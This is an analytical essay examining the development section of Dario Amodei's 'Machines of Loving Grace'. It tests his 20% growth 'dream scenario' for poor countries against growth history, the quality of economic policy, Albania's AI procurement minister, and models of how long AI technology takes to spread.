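# Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" on AI and growth in the developing world

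## What Amodei's section claims and what 20% growth would mean

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is a long essay on what advanced AI could do for the world if everything goes right. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former researcher in biology and neuroscience. The essay covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. In the third section, on development, Amodei considers whether the benefits would reach poor countries and calls 20% annual economic growth there a "dream scenario". He claims less authority here than in biology, describing himself as an "informed amateur" in development economics. He is sure he will get plenty of things wrong and hopes that a group of experts will write a better version. Few economists have answered the section directly, though many have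 worked on the questions it raises.

### The framework

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do at a computer. It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time, and it runs in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. His forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after such AI exists, whenever that is, so slow growth in poor countries before then is not evidence against them.

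Much of the essay depends on the returns to intelligence, or how much more a task yields when more intelligence goes into it and everything else stays the same. Amodei adapts the idea from the economics of production. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Extra intelligence likewise does little good where something else is scarce. He lists five constraints that can limit its benefits. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells, for example, take time to grow. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments limit what people can do, and physical laws limit everything.

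Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over the years as it finds ways around them, although it will not get around physical laws. He therefore rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. The closest economic research he knows of concerns general purpose technologies (those that many industries come to use, like electricity) and the intangible investments that make them productive.

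### The argument about poor countries

Amodei predicts earlier in the essay that AI could fit about a century of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10 years. He begins the section on development by asking who would get the results. Many existing treatments have not reached everyone who needs them, and the same is true of technology in general. He puts annual income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He would call it a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones.

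Amodei is less confident that AI can improve economies than that it can produce inventions. He thinks intelligence has obviously high returns in developing technology, while an economy is complex and full of human constraints. Corruption deepens poverty, which breeds more corruption, and any AI plan would have to work through weak institutions. He also doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy. A footnote gives the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Even if AI could do the planning, Amodei does not think governments would or should hand their economic policy over to it.

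Amodei bases his optimism on history. People have eradicated diseases, and many countries have gone from poor to rich. He takes it as clear that the decisions behind these successes had high returns to intelligence, and concludes that AI could probably make such decisions better than people do now. He does not support this step well enough. The successes prove that poor countries can become rich, but not that smarter decisions explain why some did and others did not, since the governments that failed may have known what to do and lacked the power or the will to do it. Amodei also argues that AI companies and rich governments have a duty to try, but this does not affect how likely they are to succeed.

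He then makes six guesses about the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, with quite different degrees of confidence:

- Health: this is the area where he is "perhaps most optimistic". He thinks a good fraction of AI-driven health benefits, maybe 50%, could reach even the poorest countries in that time.
- Economic growth: he is "hopeful, though not confident" that AI can bring unprecedented growth rates. The 20% is a goal, and he says plainly that it will not happen by default.
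- Food: AI "could" bring a second Green Revolution, a repeat of the 20th century's great rise in crop yields. He attaches no probability.
- Climate: he expects AI to improve the relevant technologies and sees good reason to think that cutting emissions will become much cheaper.
- Inequality within countries: he is fairly optimistic about access to new technology, mainly in rich countries, and less so about the distribution of wealth.
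- Opting out: he worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, but suspects that the problem will fade with time.

Amodei writes that climate change will hit poor countries hardest and slow their development. He guesses that AI-assisted research will improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and that cheaper technology will then remove many of the objections to cutting emissions and leave poor countries freer to grow. This seems reasonable, but it concerns future emissions, and poor countries would spend the decade in question living with warming from earlier ones. The guess also matters more to the growth target than its place in the list suggests. According to the World Bank's summary data page *Low & middle income*, these countries emitted 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2024, excluding land use. Ten years of 20% growth with unchanged emissions per dollar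 of output would take that above 20 tonnes. To prevent that increase, clean energy would have to spread about as fast as these economies grew.

Amodei gives two reasons for thinking that new treatments will not stay "only for the rich" within a country. Markets tend to bring down the price of valuable technology, as they did with cell phones, and democratic governments respond to citizens who demand access. He offers both reasons chiefly for the developed world, where he says markets work better and states are better able to carry out their decisions. By the same reasoning, a poor country should expect a less equal result, and he does not say what would offset this. He treats inequality of wealth as a separate and harder problem and leaves it to the essay's last section, where he mentions a universal basic income as probably only a small part of an answer. The growth target concerns averages,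 so it does not specify how gains would be distributed within a country.

### How the 20% is made up

GDP per capita is a country's yearly output divided by its population. To compare countries, output is usually converted to a common currency either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which accounts for the lower cost of rent, haircuts and much else in poor countries. The World Bank reports purchasing power parity figures in "international dollars", each of which buys as much in any country as one US dollar buys in the United States. The US figure is therefore the same on both measures, while a poor country's is usually several times higher at purchasing power parity. India's GDP per capita is about $2,700 at market rates and $11,700 at purchasing power parity. Amodei's $2,000 for sub-Saharan Africa is a market-rate figure.

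Catch-up growth happens when a poorer country grows faster than the frontier economies, which already use the most productive technology, and so narrows the income gap.

Amodei reaches 20% by adding 10 percentage points that would come from economic decisions made with AI's help to 10 that would come from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technology, including medicine. The first figure has a precedent in the growth of roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century. He supports the second with examples, such as the rapid spread of cell phones in Africa, but gives no estimate that leads to that figure.

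Adding ten points for technology to the East Asian 10% counts some gains twice, because the 10% was those countries' entire growth and already included whatever they gained by adopting foreign technology. The addition works only if AI would improve on the East Asian planners or the new technology would be worth far more than what those countries imported. Amodei thinks AI might exceed the East Asian record, and he may well believe the new technology would be worth far more too, but he does not separate East Asia's gains from planning and its gains from imported technology.

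Current growth is far below either figure. Output in low- and middle-income countries grew 4.4% in 2024, according to the World Bank. Viet Nam, which the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) singles out for one of the strongest sustained runs in its region, grew 7% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. An economy growing 4.4% a year doubles in about 16 years, while one growing 20% a year doubles in less than four.

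### Sub-Saharan Africa and China

Amodei writes that if the dream scenario came true, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current GDP per capita in 5 to 10 years. Growth of 20% a year would raise the region's GDP per capita from his starting figure of $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China* gives $12,951 for 2023, the last full year before the essay, and $13,862 for 2025. The region would therefore get close to China's level only after about ten years. Reaching it in five would take growth of about 45% a year.

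That calculation treats the 20% as growth per person. Amodei writes only of "GDP growth", which normally means total output, and sub-Saharan Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year. Allowing for that, output per person would be about $9,700 after ten years. If only one of his two 10% contributions to growth came through, total output would grow by 10% a year, and output per person would be about $4,100 after ten years.

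His starting point is also a little high. In the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita* series, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa was $1,865 in 2022, $1,681 in 2023 and $1,533 in 2024. These figures use market exchange rates, so they fall when currencies lose value against the dollar, and the drop can overstate the change in living standards. From $1,533, the region would need about 12 years of 20% growth per person to reach China's 2025 level, or about 14 years if the 20% is growth in total GDP.

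The table also shows results for two larger groups of countries, the World Bank's *Lower middle income* group (3.12 billion people) and all low- and middle-income countries (6.56 billion). The starting figures are in current US dollars at market exchange rates. The later columns add only the assumed growth and ignore inflation and changes in exchange rates. The last column assumes yearly population growth of 2.5% for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.3% for the lower-middle-income group and 1.0% for all low- and middle-income countries.

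| Starting point | GDP per capita at the start | After 5 years at 20% per person | After 10 years at 20% per person | After 10 years if the 20% is total GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa, Amodei | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,400 | $9,700 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, World Bank, 2024 | $1,533 | $3,800 | $9,500 | $7,400 |
| Lower-middle-income countries, World Bank, 2024 | $2,545 | $6,300 | $15,800 | $13,800 |
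| All low- and middle-income countries, World Bank, 2024 | $6,002 | $14,900 | $37,200 | $33,600 |

### The rest of the developing world and the United States

Amodei adds that the same growth would raise "much of the rest of the developing world" above the current US level. To pass his US figure of $75,000 in ten years, a country must start at about $12,100 per person, or about $30,100 to pass it in five. For fiscal year 2026, the World Bank classified countries with national income per person (a measure close to GDP per capita) of $4,496 to $13,935 as upper-middle-income, and those above that as high-income. At market rates, then, the claim can hold only for countries near the top of the middle-income range.

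China, Mexico, Turkey, Malaysia, Argentina and Kazakhstan were above $12,100 in 2025. Brazil, at about $10,700, and Indonesia, at about $5,100, were below it. The average for all low- and middle-income countries would end the decade at roughly half of Amodei's US figure, and lower-middle-income countries would end it only a little above China's current level. Amodei's phrase "much of the rest" is accurate at market rates mostly because of China, which has about a fifth of the developing world's people. The US figure has risen since the essay, to about $90,000 in 2025. To reach that, a country must start at about $14,500, and China falls slightly short.

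The claim holds up much better at purchasing power parity. The US figure stays the same, while China starts at about $29,300, Brazil at $23,400, Egypt at $20,200, Viet Nam at $18,100 and Indonesia at $17,700. At 20% annual growth, all five would pass even the $90,000 within ten years. India, starting at $11,700, would reach about $73,000, just short of Amodei's original $75,000, and Bangladesh and Pakistan would fall further short. On this measure "much of the rest of the developing world" is a fair description, though it would leave out most of South Asia, the region with the most poor people outside Africa.

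The comparison between Africa and China also changes at purchasing power parity. With 20% annual growth per person, any country that starts above about $4,700 would reach China's level within ten years. Kenya and Nigeria start above that threshold, but Ethiopia, at $3,300, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at $1,700, do not. However, Amodei's own figure for Africa is at market rates, and at those rates the statement about the rest of the developing world fails for most of the countries it seems to describe. In his favour, prices in fast-growing poor countries tend to rise towards rich-country levels (the Balassa–Samuelson effect), which would raise their market-rate incomes faster than output growth alone. It is hard to say by how much, because growth this fast would have no precedent.

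These calculations follow Amodei in comparing future incomes in poor countries with *current* American income. The future gap also depends on American growth, which would presumably speed up if powerful AI were built there. By his figures, the average American now has 37.5 times the income of the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. Ten years of 20% growth per person in Africa would cut that to about 7 times if American income per person grew 2% a year, and to about 16 times if it grew 10%. If American income per person also grew 20% a year, Africans would be six times richer, but Americans would still have 37.5 times their income. Amodei allows for something like this when he writes that those who are behind will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

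## Whether AI could make economic policy good enough for 10% growth

Amodei expects half of the 20% to come from better economic decisions. He credits East Asia's growth to human planners who pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports and resisting the temptation to rely on natural resources. He thinks it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed their results. For that to happen across the developing world, four things would have to be true:

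1. East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year because their planners made good decisions.
2. Other poor countries lack good decisions more than they lack the power or the will to carry them out.
3. AI would make better decisions than officials make now.
4. Governments would follow its advice.

### The record of very fast growth

Amodei's 10% figure is high for most of East Asia. China averaged close to 10% for about three decades after its reforms began in 1978. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore came near that rate in the 1960s and 1970s, but in the 1980s and 1990s, the period Amodei names, they averaged roughly 7 to 9%. Ten years of growth at 8% multiplies output by 2.2, compared with 2.6 at 10%.

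Even 7% annual growth is rare over long periods. The Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of policymakers and economists, counted 13 economies in *The Growth Report* (2008) that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since 1950. Nine of them were in East or South-East Asia. Botswana was the only one in sub-Saharan Africa, and it had both diamonds and an unusually honest government to manage them.

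A few countries have grown by 20% or more in a year, mostly after finding oil. Guyana began pumping offshore oil in December 2019, and its output grew by about 20% or more in every year from 2020 to 2024, and by more than 60% in 2022. It has fewer than a million people, and foreign companies brought the capital and the expertise. Equatorial Guinea grew even faster in the late 1990s, but its economy has shrunk in most years since 2013. Neither boom depended on especially good economic policy, and a country without oil cannot copy either.

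Fast growth also tends to fade. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. Episodes of growth above 6% per person had a median length of nine years, and growth then usually fell back to near the world average of about 2%. This matters less to Amodei than to someone forecasting China's next 30 years, because he needs fast growth for only 5 to 10 years, but he needs it in dozens of countries at the same time. The finding also bears on why East Asia grew. The quality of a country's officials changes slowly while growth rates change quickly, so something else must explain much of the difference between a good decade and a bad one.

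### What the East Asian planners contributed

Economists have argued for decades about how much the planners mattered. Alice Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), and Robert Wade, in *Governing the Market* (1990), argued that the governments of South Korea and Taiwan drove growth by steering loans and trade protection to chosen industries. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) attributed growth mainly to stable prices, high saving, schooling and openness to exports, and concluded that attempts to promote particular industries had generally failed.

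In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young measured how much of the growth in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan came from more workers, better schooling and more capital, and how much came from using them more productively. Outside agriculture, productivity grew by only 0.2% a year in Singapore and by 2.3% in Hong Kong, the highest of the four. Other economists have disputed the Singapore figure. Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) found that the industries South Korea targeted in the 1970s grew faster than other industries and stayed ahead after the policy ended. This is good evidence that the planners achieved something, but it does not overturn Young's finding that most of the growth came from investment and schooling.

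If Young is broadly right, better decisions alone could not produce 10% growth. China invested around 40% of its output in its fastest decades, about four percentage points for each point of growth. Sub-Saharan Africa invests a little over 20%. At China's ratio that would yield growth of 5 to 6%, so to reach 10% the region would have to nearly double its investment rate or get nearly twice as much growth from each dollar as China did. AI might help governments choose better projects and attract foreign capital. It could not quickly give today's adult workers the schooling they missed, though it might make up for some of it.

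The planners also had relationships that are hard to copy. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) draws on the sociologist Peter Evans, who found that officials in South Korea and Taiwan combined independence from business interests with close ties to firms. Officials need both, because they are unresponsive without the ties and end up serving the firms without the independence. Automated procurement checks might make officials more independent. But trust between ministries and companies took decades to build in East Asia, and Rethink Priorities sees no obvious way for AI to speed that up. Rethink Priorities' essay does not mention Amodei, and it sets superintelligence aside.

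### Whether poor countries lack good decisions

The AI Amodei describes would outperform Nobel Prize winners, but a government might not follow its advice. W. Arthur Lewis, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1979, became chief economic adviser to Kwame Nkrumah's government in Ghana in 1957. He left after little more than a year because Nkrumah kept choosing projects for political reasons against his advice.

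Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think cases like this are typical. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012) they reject what they call the "ignorance hypothesis", the view that poor countries are poor because their leaders do not know which policies work. They argue that leaders often choose bad policies because they or their supporters profit from them. One of their examples is a later Ghanaian leader, Kofi Busia, who kept the currency overvalued because this favoured politically powerful urban groups. When a crisis forced him to devalue in December 1971, riots followed, and within weeks the army overthrew him and reversed the devaluation. Better advice would not have helped Busia much, since adopting the sound policy led to his overthrow.

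This objection is strong, but it does not apply to every country. China's growth took off after reforms in 1978, under the same ruling party that had kept the country poor, and Viet Nam's accelerated after similar reforms in 1986. In both countries the leaders came to want growth, and their choice of policy then made an enormous difference. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that growth under such governments is possible but will not last. But ten years of fast growth would be enough for Amodei's scenario. His argument is most plausible for governments that already want growth but are unsure how to get it. He does not estimate how many of these there are.

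Governments willing to adopt good policies may still be unable to carry them out. In a study published in 2014, Alberto Chong and colleagues mailed letters to nonexistent addresses in 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return such mail. Some countries returned every letter and others returned none. The rule was the same everywhere and took no cleverness to follow, so the differences came from how well each postal service did its job. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use this study in *Building State Capability* (2017). They rate only 8 of 102 historically developing countries as having strong state capacity, the ability of a government to carry out what it decides. They also warn of "isomorphic mimicry", in which a weak state copies the laws and agencies of a strong one without gaining the ability to do the work.

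Powerful AI could supply some of this ability. Millions of copies could check tax returns, compare bids and monitor land use from satellite images, work that many governments lack the staff to do. Amodei makes a related point about public services in his section on governance. This seems a better argument than the one about finance ministers, because poor countries clearly have a shortage of such staff. Rethink Priorities agrees that these tools could help where institutions already work reasonably well, but argues that a tax system run by AI achieves little if nobody will make powerful people pay.

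The same essay also describes ways AI could make governments worse. Cheap surveillance would let rulers suppress dissent more easily than they could win support through growth. Automation would make elites less dependent on a productive workforce, and that dependence has historically given ordinary people bargaining power. Demand for cobalt and other minerals used in AI hardware would enrich whoever controls the mines, often in countries with weak institutions. These are risks rather than forecasts, and Rethink Priorities does not estimate their size. If they came about, they would weaken the motives for growth that AI advice depends on.

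Albert Schram, a former head of a university in Papua New Guinea, is one of the few people to have responded directly to Amodei's section. Schram (2024), in *The AI Development Fallacy*, argues that corruption and weak governance are among the problems technology is least able to solve, and that development economists' plans have repeatedly failed under local conditions. He is right that Amodei does not explain how AI would overcome these obstacles, but his evidence is uneven. He lists the Green Revolution among the failures, although it greatly raised crop yields, and he says that mobile internet has had "vanishingly little impact" on living standards. But Rethink Priorities reports that M-Pesa, a mobile money service in East Africa, reduced poverty and helped people through hard times, though there is much less evidence that it raised productivity across the economy. Schram also treats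 the 20% growth figure as a prediction, although Amodei offers it as a goal.

Amodei concedes much of this, and he wants governments to adopt AI policymakers only in ways that respect self-determination. He answers that some "targeted interventions" may get around human constraints. The clearest examples in his essay are medical, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, and he gives no equivalent for economic policy.

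### Whether AI would decide better

Amodei doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners who abolished markets in land, machines and materials would have no prices for them, and so no way to tell which use was worth most. Friedrich Hayek later added that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly and often never gets written down.

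AI finance ministers would mostly avoid this problem, because they would adjust a few policies and leave the rest to markets. South Korea's planners similarly gave cheap credit to firms that met export targets. Officials did not have to work out for themselves which firms were worth supporting, because they could see which ones foreign customers bought from. This makes the policy easier to copy, but also suggests that the policy needed less intelligence than Amodei supposes.

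A shortage of evidence may also limit AI. In *Growth Accelerations* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik identified more than 80 cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth sped up and stayed higher for at least eight years. Most of these accelerations did not follow major economic reforms, and countries that did reform usually saw no acceleration. AI might find patterns that economists have missed, but it would have only about 200 countries to study and could not rerun their histories. Amodei thinks particle physicists face the same limit and would not do drastically better with superintelligence until they had more data. AI could help governments run more experiments and collect better statistics, but the results would take time.

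An AI adviser could also help businesses without going through governments. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could use WhatsApp to ask questions of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which replied with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and the median participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups four times about revenue and profits.

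The adviser's average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so it may have made no difference overall. Owners whose businesses performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it. Those above the median did about 15% better, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.07).

The researchers first thought the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. They dropped this explanation in the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, after finding that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise,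 which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, one car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, let alone powerful AI, and it had only the information the owners typed. A better adviser with access to a firm's accounts might have persuaded the weaker owners not to cut prices. So the trial is poor evidence about how good AI advice can become, but better evidence that the value of advice depends on who decides how to use it. These owners at least wanted their businesses to make money, while a minister may have other aims. Even if the 15% gain is real and lasts, it would happen only once, and an economy growing by 10% a year gains that much in about 18 months.

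### Whether governments would hand over decisions

Amodei expects some governments to be enthusiastic about AI policymakers and others to be sceptical. Albania's government has been the most enthusiastic in public. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system that began as a chatbot on a government website, as the minister in charge of public procurement. He promised that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Albania is richer than the countries Amodei worries about most, but corruption in government contracts is the kind of problem he has in mind.

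Rama delegated much less than he announced. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for Diella. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real power to make decisions.

Prosecutors then opened an investigation into the National Agency for the Information Society, the government agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted by August 2026. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The contracts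 in question do not cover Diella's development. The agency was still under investigation in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

The government has not dropped the plan. Rama has since presented a new procurement system in which Diella would gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers and help draft tenders and assess bids. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency, says that people will still make the decisions and that work on the system is only about to start. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn next year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

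Diella has not yet run a tender, so nobody knows whether it would run one well. Rama also says that contracts awarded without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If so, Albania made its largest improvement on this measure without AI. The measure does not capture tenders that are formally open but rigged, which prosecutors allege happened at the agency. AI might be good at spotting rigged tenders, but officials would still control what data it received and whether anyone acted on its warnings.

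## Whether poor countries would catch up as AI technology spreads

The other 10 points of growth in the dream scenario would come from technology that spreads without anyone directing it. Besides medicine, Amodei mentions energy technology, transport drones, better building materials and logistics. He cites the mobile phone as a precedent, since it reached most of sub-Saharan Africa because companies could make money selling it there. In a footnote, he adds that phones improved so fast that most people now have phones of similar quality.

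Useful technology tends to spread, as Karthik Tadepalli, a development economist who moved into AI safety, says in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026). He expects most of AI's long-run effect to come from the things it helps people invent. But technology can spread without raising incomes by 10% a year. Mali had about a fifth of Britain's income per person in 1800 and has about a twenty-fifth now, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), even though the benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached the whole world.

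### Arrival and use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri traced 25 technologies across 139 countries over about two centuries, measuring separately how long each took to arrive and how heavily people then used it. Rafael Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) summarises their results. A technology took an average of 42 years after its invention to reach a country, but mobile phones took 14 and the internet 6. The adoption lag, the number of years by which one country trails another, has also shrunk. Slow countries got mobile phones about 8 years after fast ones, and the internet about 6 years after.

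Once countries outside the West have a technology, they use it about 47% as much as Western countries do. This gap in use has widened, especially for recent technologies, and Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to it.

The mobile phone is therefore a weaker precedent than Amodei suggests. Its spread shows how fast a cheap consumer product can reach people, but the 10 percentage points of annual growth would have to come from farms, factories and power companies producing more. Even for M-Pesa, there is limited evidence that it raised productivity.

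AI is following a similar pattern so far. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* compared each country's use of Anthropic's model Claude with the country's working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Claude is only one product, but activity on Windows devices also shows poorer countries lagging in AI use, according to Coefficient Giving's summary of Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues' *Unlocking the potential* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report on sub-Saharan Africa. The Windows data miss people who use AI only on their phones, who are probably numerous in Africa, but may still be the better guide to productivity because much office work happens on computers.

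Poor countries also have less of the work that AI does best. The economist Daniel Björkegren, a co-author of the working paper *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026), applies Amodei's idea of returns to intelligence to poor countries in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. Fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries, so poorer countries have fewer people who can direct AI tools. They also have fewer digital records for AI to work from. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, because other things hold those farms back. According to *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, about 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3% in high-income countries.

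Björkegren also sees reasons why AI could spread faster than this suggests. If intelligence becomes cheap enough, a small manufacturer could get designs that once required a team of engineers. Countries with few professionals may also resist AI less and allow uses that rich countries block.

The World Bank is more optimistic about AI in developing countries than the United Nations Development Programme. The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* calls AI a rare path to greater prosperity and recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work over text messages and basic phones. The report finds that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). If those jobs were of average productivity and AI doubled their output, total output would rise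 by about 16%, or 1.5% a year over a decade. The UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could end about fifty years of poor countries catching up with rich ones. Both organisations are assessing less capable AI than Amodei describes.

### A model of the lag

Latham-Proença works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, where he makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. His model covers what happens to poor countries if AI makes the frontier economies grow much faster. This is nearly the same question as Amodei's, though the model does not address his essay.

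In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks or filing taxes. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As AI makes machines more cost-effective, tasks pass from people to machines, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest remain. Growth speeds up during this shift. While some tasks still need people, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to go with it. Once machines can do everything, including build more machines, that limit disappears. Latham-Proença assumes the shift takes 15 years in the frontier economies and raises their growth from 2% to 18% a year.

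Poor countries go through the same process D years later, where

D = h × log₂(r)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and r is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country than at the frontier. If r is 10, the country has to wait until machines cost a tenth as much, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or about 10 years if each halving takes three. Latham-Proença's central estimate is also about 10 years, but he gets it mainly from Comin and Mestieri's data, by taking 6 to 8 years for technology to arrive and adding a few more because poor countries use it less intensively.

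He gives four reasons to expect a lag:

- Rich economies do more cognitive work, which AI will probably automate first. (The formula leaves this out, because it assumes that all countries have the same mix of tasks.)
- Machines are expensive, and poor countries have less money and pay higher interest.
- Low wages make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi.
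- Machines need reliable electricity, internet connections and skilled managers, which poor countries have less of.

The same lag produces a much larger income gap when the frontier is growing fast. A country that trails by 10 years has the income the frontier had 10 years ago. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, its income is about 1.2 times that country's (1.02¹⁰). At 18% a year, it is about 5.2 times as high (1.18¹⁰).

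| Frontier growth per year | Income gap with a 5-year lag | With a 10-year lag | With a 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 18% | 2.3 times | 5.2 times | 27 times |

Latham-Proença's own central figure is 4.95, because he counts only the extra growth due to AI and compounds it continuously. He applies it to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. He values each year cut from the lag at $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

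In this model, poor countries' average income still rises from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 in 25 years with the lag, and to roughly $108,000 without it. But if the automation wave begins when powerful AI arrives, poor countries get no extra growth from it during the first 10 years, which is the whole period Amodei forecasts. The extra growth reaches his 10 percentage points in about year 20, and total growth comes close to 20% in year 25.

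The 18% figure also depends on demanding assumptions. Latham-Proença takes it from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which a fully automated economy invests 56% of its output. Even China invested a far smaller share during its decades of fastest growth.

### Objections to the model

The results depend on robots taking over physical work as well as office work. Latham-Proença concedes that his main point would otherwise matter much less, because poor countries could specialise in physical goods for export. If machines took over only half of the tasks people now do, frontier growth would peak at 7.7%, and a 10-year lag would leave poor countries behind by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 5.

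AI might also shorten the lag. For example, a chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find engineers might use AI instead. Latham-Proença hopes so, but does not think this would outweigh his four barriers. The objection looks stronger under his own formula. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, a tenfold disadvantage would cause a lag of only 3.3 years, and the gap would be about 1.7. Costs could well fall that quickly in Amodei's scenario, where millions of AI researchers improve the machines. Latham-Proença acknowledges that a very fast takeoff and a very long lag do not fit together well.

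Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected from the other side that many poor countries never fully adopt new technologies. Much of the world still lacks full access to electricity, generations after its invention. According to Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença replied that he is probably being too optimistic here and kept the assumption for simplicity. He finds two other objections less convincing. Rich countries might regulate AI so heavily that they slow themselves down, but he expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to prevent this. Booming rich economies might buy more from poor ones, but he expects this to help mainly mining, energy and tourism.

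### How fast rich countries would grow

Amodei has said more about rich countries since the essay. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes him saying AI could push growth to around 10 to 15% a year. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said 10 to 20% and attributed this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, although the essay gives 20% as a goal for the developing world. He also worried that growth could reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while barely speeding up elsewhere, which he called "a pretty messed up world".

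The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas responded to forecasts of this kind, including Amodei's, in September 2026. They accept that growth could become very fast if machines could make more machines without human labour. But they call double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, according to *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença's follow-up to his August post. Their reasons are that firms adopt technology slowly, most work is physical, and people shift their spending towards whatever stays scarce. Because of this shift, as automated goods become cheap, services such as care and teaching take up more of the economy and hold down average growth.

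Latham-Proença expects faster growth than that, and says that believers in AI have been right more often than sceptics over the past five years. But that record is mostly about what AI can do, while Moll and Imas's argument is about how quickly an economy can make use of it. If Moll and Imas are right, a lag would do little harm, but AI would also add much less to growth. Poor countries that eventually got the same boost as rich ones would gain two or three percentage points, not 10.

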